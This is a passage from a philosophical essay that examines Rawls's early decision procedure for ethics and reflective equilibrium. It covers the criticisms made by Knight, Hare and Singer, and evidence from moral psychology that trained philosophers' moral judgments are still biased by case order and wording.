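Perhaps the most convincing explanation is that the panel did not suit the new role of revision. In 1951 an investigator could collect the judges' verdicts and then look for principles. But if the judgments that matter are the ones people would hold after considering rival theories, she can't collect them in advance and would have to take every judge through the whole process. That would be more work, but a panel would still be possible. Thirty competent people could each work towards a wide equilibrium and then compare results to see whether they agreed.

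### Knight's case against the confidence condition

Rawls kept the requirement that people feel confident of their considered judgments, because he thought hesitant ones were likely to be mistaken. Knight would drop it. He imagines two principles, P and Q, that give different verdicts on each of ten cases. A person hesitantly accepts P's verdict in nine cases and is completely confident of Q's in the tenth. If only confident judgments count, Q fits her judgments better than P, although she agrees with P in nine cases out of ten.

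Knight doesn't put weights on the judgments, but doing so makes the point clearer. Give the confident judgment a weight of 1 and each hesitant judgment a weight of w. P then scores 9w on its nine cases and Q scores 1, so P fits better if

9w > 1, or w > 1/9.

The confidence condition sets w at zero, so no number of hesitant judgments could outweigh a single confident one. Knight thinks the person should weigh the judgments while she reflects, and that the rules shouldn't decide the matter beforehand. He does not insist that P must win.

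Knight's 2017 chapter gives a more realistic example. Someone firmly believes that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism, but believes less firmly in privacy, public trials and limits on detention before trial. If she has to set the hesitant beliefs aside, her principles will permit almost any violation of civil rights for the sake of security. He also thinks the condition is unnecessary, since people are more likely to give up a hesitant judgment anyway when it conflicts with something else.

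His argument is persuasive for the later method. Nine hesitant judgments can be better evidence than one confident one, unless they all come from the same mistake. The argument is weaker against the 1951 procedure, which could draw on many judges and everyday cases and so would lose less by excluding hesitant verdicts.

### What each person now has to do

The 1951 procedure certifies judges so that other people can use their verdicts. An investigator with no moral views of her own could in principle find the judges and check whether a set of principles matches their verdicts. In the 1971 method, each person examines their own judgments, so no one has to be certified as competent.

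How much of this work a person could delegate depends on how freely she may revise her judgments. DePaul, whom Knight quotes, describes a conservative version of reflective equilibrium in which people revise only to remove inconsistencies, and always give up the judgment they were less committed to at the start. Once someone had recorded a person's initial judgments and how committed she was to each, anyone with the right rational capacities, or "perhaps a machine", could do the rest. DePaul and Knight prefer a radical version, in which reflection can overturn even firmly held judgments. People also cannot delegate the experiences that Knight says they should seek out to make up for gaps in their own lives. Knight suggests, for example, that a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women.

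Other people can still help correct a person's judgments. The political philosopher David Miller doubts that a person can tell by introspection alone, without finding out whether those around her agree, that a judgment is a considered one. Knight isn't sure that this counts against Rawls, who does allow other people's opinions to help us think clearly, but he agrees that we should take their judgments seriously. Knight leaves the final decision to the individual, because a society's shared beliefs may come from factual error, self-interest or brute strength.

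Under the 1971 method, the magistrate who released the preacher can no longer appeal to competent judges when his neighbours question her principles. She can only give them her arguments and ask them to compare the principles with their own considered judgments, and they may reach a different conclusion.

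## Was Hare right that the method only reports what people think?

When the magistrate can only ask her critics to consult their own judgments, she may seem to be asking who agrees with her rather than justifying her decision. R. M. Hare (1919–2002), a professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, thought Rawls's method amounted to no more than this. His 1973 review attacks *A Theory of Justice*, which has no panel of competent judges, so his arguments may not apply to the 1951 paper. Only some of them do, and one of those works better against the paper than against the book.

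### Hare's complaint about moral words

Kuklick (2022), in *John Rawls and R. M. Hare*, calls Hare's review "impassioned and irate". It was ten thousand words long, and the *Philosophical Quarterly* had to spread it over two issues. Hare predicted that the book would waste many people's time and described Rawls's early articles as promising but unclear.

Hare had long distrusted moral intuition. He spent three and a half years as a prisoner of the Japanese during the Second World War, and Kuklick quotes his later remark that examples of cultural diversity made him stop believing in an objective moral standard that people know by intuition.

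In the review, Hare distinguishes four topics that a moral philosopher must address. Philosophical methodology concerns what philosophers are trying to do and how they should do it. Ethical analysis covers the meaning and logic of moral words, and moral methodology covers how people should reason about moral questions. The fourth topic is normative questions, such as how a society should distribute wealth. According to Weissbord, in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, Hare thinks that Rawls misunderstands philosophical methodology and neglects ethical analysis, and that he therefore lacks the tools for moral methodology and has no firm support for his normative conclusions.

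The charge of neglect applies to the 1951 paper too, since Rawls says there that he is not analysing the meaning of ethical terms. He thinks he can find out which principles fit people's verdicts without knowing what those people mean by "just". Hare worries that without an account of what "ought" means, we can't tell which moral arguments are valid. The word has many uses, and not all of them are moral. *Richard M Hare*, a profile on the website Utilitarianism.net, gives the example "If you want to rob the bank, you ought to plan your getaway carefully", which is good advice but not a moral judgment.

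Rawls's first principle of justice requires people to judge all conflicting claims by the same principles. He offers it, like the other six, as something to check against competent judges' verdicts. Hare would say that this check is unnecessary. In his view, anyone who applies different moral standards to two situations while admitting that they are alike in every general respect has contradicted himself. If Hare is right, Rawls was looking for evidence of something he could have learnt from the meaning of "ought". But Rawls points out that this principle leaves open which standards to use, and most disputes about justice are about that.

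### Grammar and anthropology

Rawls wrote in 1971 that considered judgments in reflective equilibrium are facts against which we can check principles. Hare replied that the only facts here are about what people say when they have thought carefully. These facts show that people hold certain opinions, but they aren't enough to show whether the opinions are right.

Hare's argument uses Rawls's comparison with grammar. A linguist is right to test a theory of English against what English speakers say when they speak carefully, because they have authority over what is correct in their language. If everyone in a region says "I might could come", that is correct grammar in their dialect, but if they all say that servants deserve less sleep than their masters, it doesn't follow that servants do. For Hare, a theory that we can check against people's actual moral judgments is an anthropological theory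 about what people think they ought to do, not a theory about what they ought to do.

This is a strong objection to the comparison with grammar, but the 1951 paper compares ethics with inductive logic instead. People don't have the authority over good reasoning that they have over their language. A gambler who feels sure that black is due is wrong, however many people agree with him. Yet hardly anyone accuses philosophers who study induction of doing anthropology. Rawls can therefore say that starting from people's judgments doesn't commit him to treating them as infallible.

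Rawls gives Hare's objection some support in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* by calling explication "an empirical inquiry". If a researcher finds that seven principles match every verdict competent judges gave in noise disputes, she has learnt something about those judges. To conclude that the principles are right, she needs another premise that connects what the judges think to what is just.

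### Agreement, intuition and subjectivism

Hare also accuses Rawls of subjectivism, the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on what people think or feel about it. Rawls had written in 1971 that only the views of the reader and the author count for the purposes of his book. Hare reads this as replacing the question "Am I right?" with "Do you and I agree?" He says that if Rawls finds enough readers who share with him "a cosy unanimity in their considered judgments", they will all congratulate one another on having found the truth.

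The two-person version of this charge doesn't apply to the 1951 procedure, which gives no special standing to the opinions of the author or the reader. But the complaint about unanimity applies with more force, because agreement among competent judges is one of the procedure's conditions for counting a judgment. A researcher who discards every verdict on which the judges disagree will find that they agree about the rest. She does learn that some verdicts remain, which wasn't guaranteed, but she can't cite the agreement as a further discovery.

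Hare uses "intuitionism" to mean relying on moral convictions without arguing for them. He complains that Rawls shapes his theory at every point to suit his intuitions, so it is no surprise that the conclusions suit them too. Rawls does this openly, and is willing to change the description of the original position if it leads to principles that conflict with considered judgments.

The 1951 method is less open to this complaint. Rawls can adjust his principles to fit the verdicts, but he can't choose the verdicts, and the principles must then deal acceptably with hard cases. He used "intuitive" to mean only that the judge reached a judgment without consciously applying ethical principles. He didn't claim that such judgments are self-evident.

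Hare expected Rawls to answer that every justification has to start from some agreement. Hare accepts that people who want to settle a moral question must first agree about the facts, the interests of those involved and logic. But he thinks agreement on substantial moral questions should be the result of the argument. He quotes Plato's *Republic*, which asks how a mere consensus could turn into knowledge if the argument starts from something nobody knows.

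The 1951 paper includes much of what Hare asks for. Competent judges discuss the principles freely, and Rawls hopes that "uncoerced opinion" will gradually converge on them. Hare and Rawls therefore disagree about whether the method may also start from moral agreement.

In *Dialogue with R. M. Hare* (1978), Hare compared Rawls with Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state with no redistributive taxation. Both taught at Harvard and had similar backgrounds, yet their books on justice reached very different political conclusions. Hare concluded that we can't depend on people's intuitions agreeing. The 1951 procedure doesn't depend on this, because it discards judgments on which competent people disagree. But if Rawls and Nozick are both competent judges, it has to discard their judgments on much of what they wrote about.

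### Singer's two societies

Peter Singer, a former student of Hare's, made a similar charge in a 1974 article. In Weissbord's summary, Singer argues that if the test of a moral theory is whether it fits someone's considered judgments, then the theory's validity depends on whose judgments we use. If two people live in different societies and have very different considered judgments, different theories may be valid for each of them, and neither person is mistaken in any meaningful sense. Singer finds nothing in Rawls's account that would make a theory valid beyond its fit with a person's revised judgments.

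Weissbord replies that Singer ignores the original position. Nobody in that position can tailor principles to their own circumstances, so people from the two societies would reason under the same constraints. This reduces the room for disagreement, but the constraints still need a justification. If Rawls's justification is that we accept them on reflection, people in a society that rejects them can ask why they should care.

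Norman Daniels's defence relies instead on the background theories in wide reflective equilibrium, such as theories of what a person is. Weissbord thinks that this helps but fails at a critical point. If we trust the background theories because they rest on considered judgments, we face Singer's original objection again. If we trust them because they lead to principles we find acceptable, we have only shown that our beliefs fit together. Richard Brandt, whom Weissbord also discusses, thinks that holding a moral belief firmly gives it no better standing than a fiction, and he asks why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another.

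Singer's example has a different result under the 1951 rules. If competent judges in the two societies give opposite verdicts on similar cases, none of those verdicts is stable, so none counts as a considered judgment. The procedure then supports neither society's theory, which avoids saying that both are right but leaves the dispute unsettled.

### O'Neil's reply

In 1976, O'Neil defended Rawls against both critics. He denied that relying on shared judgments makes Rawls a subjectivist. He argued that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that Rawls supplies one.

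This closely follows what Rawls said about objectivity in 1951, and it answers part of Hare's charge. A procedure with stated rules can show a sincere person that he is wrong, which a simple subjectivist can't allow. Frank, the neighbour who refused to listen to the pianist, can't make his verdict count by feeling strongly about it. But Hare could ask what makes the procedure rational. A society could have a precise and publicly known procedure for consulting an oracle, and its members could use it to correct one another's mistakes about what the oracle requires. Since that procedure has rules too, O'Neil needs some other reason to think Rawls's is better.

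On relativism, O'Neil points out that Rawls uses only judgments on which competent judges agree. If their judgments turned out to have nothing in common, conflicting sets of judgments might be equally valid for different societies. O'Neil thinks this is unlikely, but says we could accept that much relativism if it were the case.

His answer relies on a feature of the 1951 paper, but Hare and Singer were attacking the 1971 book, which has no competent judges and doesn't require agreement. The answer therefore defends the paper better than the book. It also concedes more than the paper requires, because if competent judges don't consistently agree on anything, no judgment meets the stability condition, and there are no considered judgments from which to derive either society's principles.

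### Description and justification

Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, suspects that many of these disputes will look different once readers separate Rawls's various accounts of reflective equilibrium. Rawls invented this technical term, and Mikhail says that Hare, Singer and even Daniels often give it their own meanings. He also says that the 1951 paper and the 1971 book differ significantly in how they connect describing people's moral judgments with justifying principles.

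The descriptive question is which principles fit people's considered judgments, and the normative question is which principles are justified. Mikhail notes that Rawls had already divided an ethical theory into explication and justification in his doctoral dissertation. Rawls keeps this division in the 1951 paper, where he says what makes an explication satisfactory and then asks what reasons there are for accepting its principles. The charge that he only reports opinions applies to the explication but ignores the justification.

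In 1951, Rawls connects the two by presuming that a satisfactory explication will at least approximate reasonable principles, if any exist. This presumption depends on the kind of judgments that the principles fit. It doesn't extend to the judgments of frightened or ignorant people, although a psychologist could describe those just as accurately.

For Rawls, a principle's fit with the judgments creates a presumption in its favor, which later tests can overturn. Courts in many countries similarly presume that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead, without claiming to have proved it, and withdraw the presumption if the person turns up. Hare is therefore wrong, at least about the 1951 version, to say that the method can show only that principles fit people's opinions.

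But the court's presumption rests on experience, because most people who disappear for that long have died. Rawls couldn't cite a record of cases in which competent judges turned out to be right. He explained how description supports justification, but he hadn't shown that his explanation was correct.

In 1951 Rawls replied to critics who hope to deduce moral decisions from a synthetic a priori proposition. His reply doesn't answer Hare, who thought that the logic of moral words, together with facts about what people want, would be enough without such a proposition.

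### Does filtering turn opinion into evidence?

A method can start from what people say and still do more than report it. After a road accident, the police collect statements from witnesses and disregard the one from a man who was drunk. The remaining statements are still only what people say, but they are evidence about the accident because sober people with a clear view usually notice which car ran the red light.

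A little probability makes the condition more exact. Let A mean that competent judges agree on a verdict, and let C mean that the verdict is correct. Their agreement is evidence for the verdict only if

P(A | C) > P(A | not C),

which says that they are more likely to agree on the verdict if it is correct than if it is not. Suppose that the chances are 60 and 20 per cent, and that we began by thinking the verdict as likely to be correct as not. Once we learn that the judges agree on it, the probability that it is correct rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. If both chances are 60 per cent, it stays at 50 per cent, and their agreement tells us only about the judges.

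Rawls's conditions remove verdicts that come from fear, personal gain or ignorance of the facts. If competent people have some ability to recognise what is just, removing these influences should increase the difference between the two chances. But the conditions can't create that ability, and without it the researcher has only an accurate description of what a carefully chosen group thinks. Rawls recognises that he is assuming the ability exists, and Hare's best point is that the conditions can't confirm this assumption.

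One way to avoid the problem is to deny that the judgments need to be evidence of anything beyond themselves. Weissbord discusses such a suggestion by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguishes two models of moral reasoning. In the natural model, moral intuitions are like observations of a moral reality independent of us. In the constructive model, they are materials from which a community builds a consistent public programme. Under the constructive model, an official who treats two similar tenants differently must either find a principle that explains the difference or change one of the decisions, because people who exercise power over others should act on principle, but she need not believe that either decision reflects a moral fact.

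Dworkin attributes the constructive model to the Rawls of 1971, and it would make Hare's demand for independent evidence largely irrelevant. Weissbord objects that the model seems to rely on people holding their convictions sincerely, and sincere people can be wrong. The constructive model also fits the 1951 paper poorly. Rawls speaks there of a capacity for *knowing* right and wrong and wants the judgments most likely to be correct, which sounds much more like the natural model. In 1951 he apparently needed judges who could detect moral facts. By 1980 he was denying that there are any such facts apart from the procedure that constructs principles of justice, so he no longer needed such judges.

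Rawls's later tests require the judges to consider the principles themselves and decide whether to accept them, as well as give verdicts. Hare could object that a researcher who observes this discussion and records the result is still only reporting what people think, and that would be true. But a judge taking part has to decide whether the principle is just, and she can't do that by predicting what she will say. The 1971 method has an advantage here because the reader examines her own judgments rather than only observing someone else's. The charge of anthropology is therefore more serious for the 1951 procedure, though the 1971 method is more vulnerable to the charge that its result depends on who happens to be reasoning.

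### Hare's alternative

Hare's own theory, universal prescriptivism, starts from two features of the moral "ought". It is prescriptive, meaning that someone who sincerely says "I ought to turn the music down" is committed to turning it down if he can. It is also universalizable, so he must make the same judgment about any situation with the same general features, including one in which he is trying to sleep while someone else plays the music.

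Suppose the pianist wants to know whether he ought to practise in the afternoon. Hare asks him to find out how strongly everyone affected wants each outcome, and then to imagine fully what it would be like to be each of them, with their preferences. Hare thinks that if the pianist does this, he will come to care about what would happen to him in the nurse's position as strongly as she does. He can then weigh the preferences as if they were all his own. If her preference for quiet has a strength of 6 and his for practising a strength of 5, he ought not to practise then. In this way, Hare moves from the meaning of "ought" to a form of utilitarianism on which we ought to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible.

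Hare does give moral intuitions a place in everyday life. People need simple habits and rules because they rarely have time to work out everyone's preferences and easily deceive themselves in their own favour. At this intuitive level, "don't wake people who work nights" may be an excellent rule. But the rule still needs a justification from critical thinking, which uses only logic and facts and gives moral intuitions no authority.

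In his London Review of Books review of Hare's 1981 book *Moral Thinking*, Thomas Nagel asks how Hare gets such a "large moral rabbit" out of a small linguistic hat. A libertarian believes that property rights are inviolable, and a socialist believes in progressive taxation. According to Hare's theory, if they both consider carefully what they mean by "right" and "wrong", they will find that they are committed to the same method. All that remains is the factual question of which social system best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected.

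The case of the pianist shows why this is hard to accept. If three passers-by also enjoy the music, each with a preference of strength 1, the total becomes 8 in favour of the piano and 6 against, so the pianist ought to carry on. Ruth objects that nobody should lose sleep so that strangers can enjoy a tune. She is willing to apply this to everyone, and she would say the same if she were one of the passers-by or the pianist. She doesn't seem to have contradicted herself or misunderstood "ought".

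Hare could answer that Ruth hasn't fully imagined all five positions, or that she is holding on to a rule that works well in ordinary cases. Either might be true, but neither is obvious from the meaning of a word. She may simply think it is wrong to treat separate people by adding up their preferences as if one person had them all. To show that she is mistaken, Hare seems to need the substantive moral claim that equally strong preferences deserve equal weight, whoever has them and however many people share them. Many people find that claim attractive, but Hare wouldn't let Rawls use that kind of support.

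Hare's starting point also depends on what people say. To find out whether "ought" is universalizable, he has to consider what competent speakers would count as a contradiction. Their judgments about this aren't moral intuitions, and he is right that speakers have authority over their own language. But the Utilitarianism.net profile allows that the category of moral norms may be only a few thousand years old and that people may have confused it with convention and etiquette. If another community used a word like "ought" with a different logic, Hare's analysis would describe how they talk, but we would still have to decide which word should guide what we do.

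Hare's scheme still has defenders, including Elstein (2013) in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*. Its demand for consistency is also useful to people who reject its utilitarian conclusion. A landlord who approves of an eviction only when he imagines someone else's family in the flat has to explain why his own family is different or change his mind. Rawls similarly requires competent judges to consider each interest as if it were their own.

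## Was Singer right that considered judgments may be inherited prejudice?

A landlord who applies the same standards to his family and his tenants may still have grown up with bad standards. In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), Peter Singer raised this worry about the judgments Rawls uses to test principles. He asked why we shouldn't assume that all our intuitive judgments about particular cases probably come from "discarded religious systems", from "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or from customs that a group once needed to survive. The passage, which Tersman quotes in *Fresh Air?* (2007), ends with the advice to forget these judgments and start again from axioms as close to self-evident as we can find.

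### Why the origin of a judgment matters

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, gives an example of moral views inherited from religion. Christianity dominated his society for nearly two thousand years, and people who no longer accept its moral authority may still hold the views on abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia that they absorbed from parents and teachers. A woman might leave the church at twenty and still feel certain at sixty that a dying man must not ask his doctor for a fatal dose. If she tests moral principles against that conviction, the church's teaching still influences the result, although she would reject the teaching if somebody cited it openly.

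How people came by their considered judgments matters, although Rawls called the causes irrelevant, because his procedure uses those judgments to test principles, much as a chemist uses measurements to test a hypothesis. A belief can have a bad origin and still be true, so a hypothesis that came to the chemist in a dream may be correct. But if she had dreamt her measurements, they couldn't support any hypothesis.

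Singer hasn't shown that all considered judgments have disreputable origins, and he puts the suggestion as a question. But he doesn't need to prove it, because anyone who uses judgments as evidence needs some reason to trust them. In 1951 Rawls at least offered one, by choosing judges likely to know things and conditions in which they are unlikely to go wrong.

### Relativism and coherent prejudices

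Singer also charged Rawls with relativism, because a theory that people test only against their own judgments might be valid for one society and not for another. Schmidt, in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, answers that coherence can be a test of whether a moral belief is justified without being what makes it true. Two historians working in different archives may have equally good grounds for opposite conclusions about who started a fire, yet they can't both be right. Two societies could also each be justified in accepting their principles while at least one of them was mistaken. This answers the charge of relativism about truth, but it doesn't help either society find out whether it is mistaken.

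In 2005 Singer repeated the charge against Rawls's later view that people construct principles of justice from their conception of themselves and their relation to society. Peoples with different conceptions might construct different principles. Singer added that relativism doesn't give cultures the protection from one another that some of its defenders hope for. If a culture values imposing its way of life on others, a relativist has no grounds for telling its members that this is wrong.

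Richard Brandt compared firm moral convictions to fictions and thought that people mostly acquire these convictions from the tradition they were raised in. According to Weissbord, he wanted people to step outside their tradition and separate what is justified now from what remains of a morality that may once have been useful. Making one's beliefs coherent doesn't achieve this, and Brandt feared that it might only be "a reshuffling of moral prejudices".

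A little arithmetic shows why he might be right. Suppose people are r times as likely to make a judgment that fits a certain principle if the principle is sound as they are if it isn't. Then n independent judgments that fit the principle multiply the odds in its favour by

rⁿ.

If r is 1.5, ten judgments turn even odds into about 58 to 1. If r is 1, the odds don't change, however many judgments we add. Judgments from the same tradition aren't independent, so they count for less than the formula implies.

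Schmidt says that defenders of reflective equilibrium typically give existing beliefs a little initial credibility just because people hold them. It isn't enough for knowledge, but it can grow when the beliefs support one another. In effect, they assume that r is slightly above 1, and Brandt asks what entitles them to assume this. Rawls's 1951 procedure allows a better answer than the later method, because it doesn't credit a belief merely because somebody holds it.

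### Sidgwick's four conditions

Singer found his alternative in the work of Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), an English utilitarian philosopher. Singer read Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* as deriving a moral theory from self-evident universal principles. One of these principles is that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other.

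Sidgwick knew that people often mistake falsehoods for self-evident truths. *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton 2010) sets out four conditions Sidgwick used to detect such mistakes.

1. The terms of the proposition must be clear and precise.
2. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, which includes asking whether one believes it only because of custom, authority or one's own preferences.
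3. It must be consistent with the other propositions that one accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody else must deny it, unless one can explain why they are mistaken.

Sidgwick thought that the rules of common-sense morality generally fail the condition of clarity while they are vague, and lose everyone's agreement once somebody makes them precise. For example, people who agree that promises ought to be kept give different answers when asked whether the rule covers a promise obtained by lying, or a promise to someone who has since died.

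The condition of careful reflection responds to Singer's worry by requiring people to look into the causes of their convictions. Rawls similarly requires a competent judge to know her own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings. But a person can look for the sources of her convictions and fail to find them. The woman who left the church, for example, may sincerely believe that her view of the fatal dose comes from concern for the patient.

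Sidgwick's condition about dissent brings back the problem of choosing judges, because a person who starts from axioms still has to know whose disagreement to take seriously. Suppose Ruth finds a principle self-evident and Desmond denies it. If she has no more reason to suspect a mistake in his thinking than in her own, Sidgwick says she should stay neutral for the time being. If she has good reason to think the mistake is his, she may remain confident. She therefore has to decide which of them is more reliable, and for that she needs something like Rawls's marks of competence. Sidgwick said he would trust his intuitions less if Immanuel Kant or the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke had rejected them.

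Sidgwick and Rawls use other people's opinions differently. In Rawls's procedure, a judgment counts as evidence only once there is reason to think that competent judges elsewhere agree with it. Skelton reads Sidgwick as counting dissent against a proposition but giving agreement no weight in its favor. In practice, either rule would disqualify most moral claims on which able people disagree.

Sidgwick's own results suggest that axioms that pass are hard to find. He held that happiness is the only ultimate good, which many philosophers deny, and Skelton observes that Sidgwick scarcely considered this disagreement. He also concluded that utilitarianism and rational egoism, the view that each person should pursue his own greatest happiness, were equally plausible. If he was right, even careful reflection on first principles leaves open whether the pianist should care about the nurse's sleep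 for her sake or only for his own.

Philosophers also disagree about whether Sidgwick worked the way Singer recommends. Sidgwick argued at length that utilitarianism fits common-sense morality well. Rawls wrote in 1971 that Sidgwick had used reflective equilibrium, so that this fit helped to justify the theory. In parts of his 1974 reply, Singer treats the fit as an argument meant only to persuade people who already accept common-sense morality, but Skelton points out that elsewhere Singer allows that common sense gives Sidgwick's intuitions some support. The second view became the usual one among scholars, but Skelton argues that Sidgwick did not treat common-sense morality as evidence at all.

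Singer later accepted that Sidgwick's method was compatible with wide reflective equilibrium, but only because, he said, the wide version had become broad enough to include every method. Schmidt replies that the label still means something, because it applies only to people who treat all their beliefs as open to question. It would exclude a philosopher who claims to have found unquestionable truths, as Descartes seems to have done. This dispute affects Singer's case against Rawls because, if Sidgwick's axioms needed even a little support from ordinary moral judgments, Singer can't use them to avoid relying on those judgments.

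### Singer's evidence from psychology

By 2005 Singer thought science had given him better reasons to distrust intuitions. Parents who prefer their own children to strangers are more likely to pass on their genes, which would explain why people everywhere feel special duties to their relatives. Monkeys pick parasites off one another and may attack those that don't return the favour, and the human sense of fairness may have begun the same way. Singer concludes that people would probably feel these duties whether or not they were right, but he doesn't infer from their evolution that they are right or wrong.

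Singer then turns to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's research on how people reach moral judgments. Haidt told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said that this was wrong. They gave reasons such as the danger of inbreeding or harm to the siblings, then remembered that the story ruled these out. Many eventually said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt concluded from this and other research that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgment and serves to defend it.

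The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene studied two well-known imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody throws a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of throwing the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

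Many philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies this difference. A variant of the case counts against one suggestion, that pushing the stranger uses him as a means while the man on the side track is merely in the way. In the variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. Diverting the trolley uses him as a means too, yet most people still approve.

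Greene suspected that the thought of pushing someone with bare hands simply causes a stronger emotional reaction. He scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was "personal", as on the footbridge. The minority who approved of personal harm that saved more lives took longer to answer and showed more activity in areas associated with reasoning.

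Singer explains these results by evolution. For most of human history, people could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved strong feelings about that kind of violence. Railway switches are too recent for people to have evolved similar feelings about them. He concludes that the two cases very probably do not differ morally, and that there is little point in building a theory to match such judgments.

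Singer admitted that Greene's results were preliminary. The finding about response times has since proved weak. In *A Reanalysis of the Personal/Impersonal Distinction in Moral Psychology Research* (2009), McGuire and colleagues found that it depended on a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harmful act. This matters because longer response times are Singer's main evidence that some people reason their way past an emotional reaction.

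Tersman finds a mistake in Singer's argument itself. Explaining a belief can mean explaining why someone holds it or why it is true. Singer explains why people judge the two cases differently, and he rightly says that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing is a million years old or two hundred. But the cases could still differ in some other way that matters morally.

It is also unclear whether emotion makes moral judgment worse. Tersman suggests that people may need empathy to find out which interests are at stake. Rawls assumed the same when he required judges to have sympathetic knowledge. Singer himself describes patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes who could still reason normally but responded very little to scenes of suffering. They broke moral rules more often than before the damage. This evidence concerns conduct more than judgment, but it hardly suggests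 that people would judge better if they felt less.

Rawls's 1951 procedure would have excluded the judgments in both studies, because both presented imaginary cases and nobody's interests conflict in the story of Julie and Mark. But the same quick reactions may affect how people judge real disputes, and if they do, his procedure depends on whether competent and reflective people can resist them.

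### Do trained judges resist bias?

Professional philosophers seem a good group to test. They are intelligent, they look for reasons on both sides, and many have thought about moral dilemmas for years. The claim that this training protects them from influences that mislead other people is called the expertise defence.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order in which people read pairs of moral cases. Order shouldn't matter, because reading the footbridge trolley case first doesn't change the facts of the switch case. But the order changed philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's.

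Philosophers had several chances to do better in a larger experiment. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The first was the switch case, and the other was either the footbridge or a version in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor.

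When the switch case came first, 24 per cent of participants rated it the same as the footbridge case, compared with 45 per cent when the footbridge came first. For the switch and trapdoor cases, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. The order mostly changed how people rated the switch case, which they judged more harshly after reading about someone who pushes or drops a man to his death. The researchers found no reliable difference between philosophers and other academics in the size of these effects.

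The experiment also tested the effect of wording. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so each saves 200 on average. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. In the first case of this kind that they read, 79 per cent of the philosophers who read about deaths chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent of those who read about lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

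The wording may have given people a reason to change their answer. David Mandel has suggested that people hear "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second case people read, but choices in that case moved towards those of people who had started with the opposite wording.

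Half the participants were told to consider arguments for and against each option and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others. The instructions and delay didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or had held stable opinions about them before the experiment. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second. This gap was larger than the one among other philosophers, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

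The evidence about principles is weaker. In the 2012 experiment, either 62 or 46 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, depending on the order in which they had seen the cases. The doctrine says that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. In 2015 the difference disappeared, with figures of 59 and 62 per cent, but the later experiment differed in several ways, so it doesn't settle whether the original finding was due to chance. If order does change which principles philosophers accept, it could also distort Rawls's test of acceptance.

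Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that experts' judgments about free will varied with their personalities. Tobia and colleagues (2013) reported that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether a case described the reader or somebody else as acting. Non-philosophers showed an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction.

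That last finding may not be real. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five possible biases, including this one, and found no reliable sign of it in either group. They had registered their plan before collecting the data. Across the five scenarios combined, irrelevant differences in presentation changed both groups' answers. The change was larger among laypeople, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

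Philosophers may have done better in one of the scenarios. Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman, whom it will kill. Some participants read that the noise would result in saving the five, and others that it would result in killing the fisherman. The wording made a significant difference to laypeople but not to philosophers, which Horvath and Wiegmann call a genuine advantage. Wiegmann later said that the difference between the two groups would stop being significant after a correction for testing several biases at once, but that he would still bet on finding it again because the effect on laypeople seems real. He and Horvath think that further experiments might show which influences philosophers can resist, but that nobody can predict this from their training.

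These studies are strong evidence against the belief that intelligence, training and a short period of reflection are enough to remove bias. They also cast doubt on Rawls's requirement that a competent judge know her own leanings, since people who knew about the effect of wording still showed it. They are weaker evidence about the rest of his procedure, because the philosophers were not selected for sympathetic knowledge of other people's interests, and ninety-eight seconds with a paragraph of text falls short of a careful inquiry in which both sides get a hearing.

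Rawls's stability condition would also remove some of the affected judgments. Suppose a hundred competent judges consider a real dispute, and half of them have just dealt with a more shocking one. If this changes their verdicts, the two halves will disagree and the procedure will discard the result. But if everyone describes such disputes by counting deaths, the wording may bias all hundred in the same direction, and their agreement would hide it.

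### If some judgments are tainted, are they all?

Tersman distinguishes two ways to turn Singer's evidence into an argument. In the first, certain emotions distort moral judgment the way alcohol distorts eyesight. A defender of Rawls can accept this. Rawls already excludes verdicts that people give out of fear, and he could exclude those shaped by other distorting influences as psychologists discover them. Tersman also objects that Singer is criticizing unreflective gut reactions, which were never supposed to count as considered judgments.

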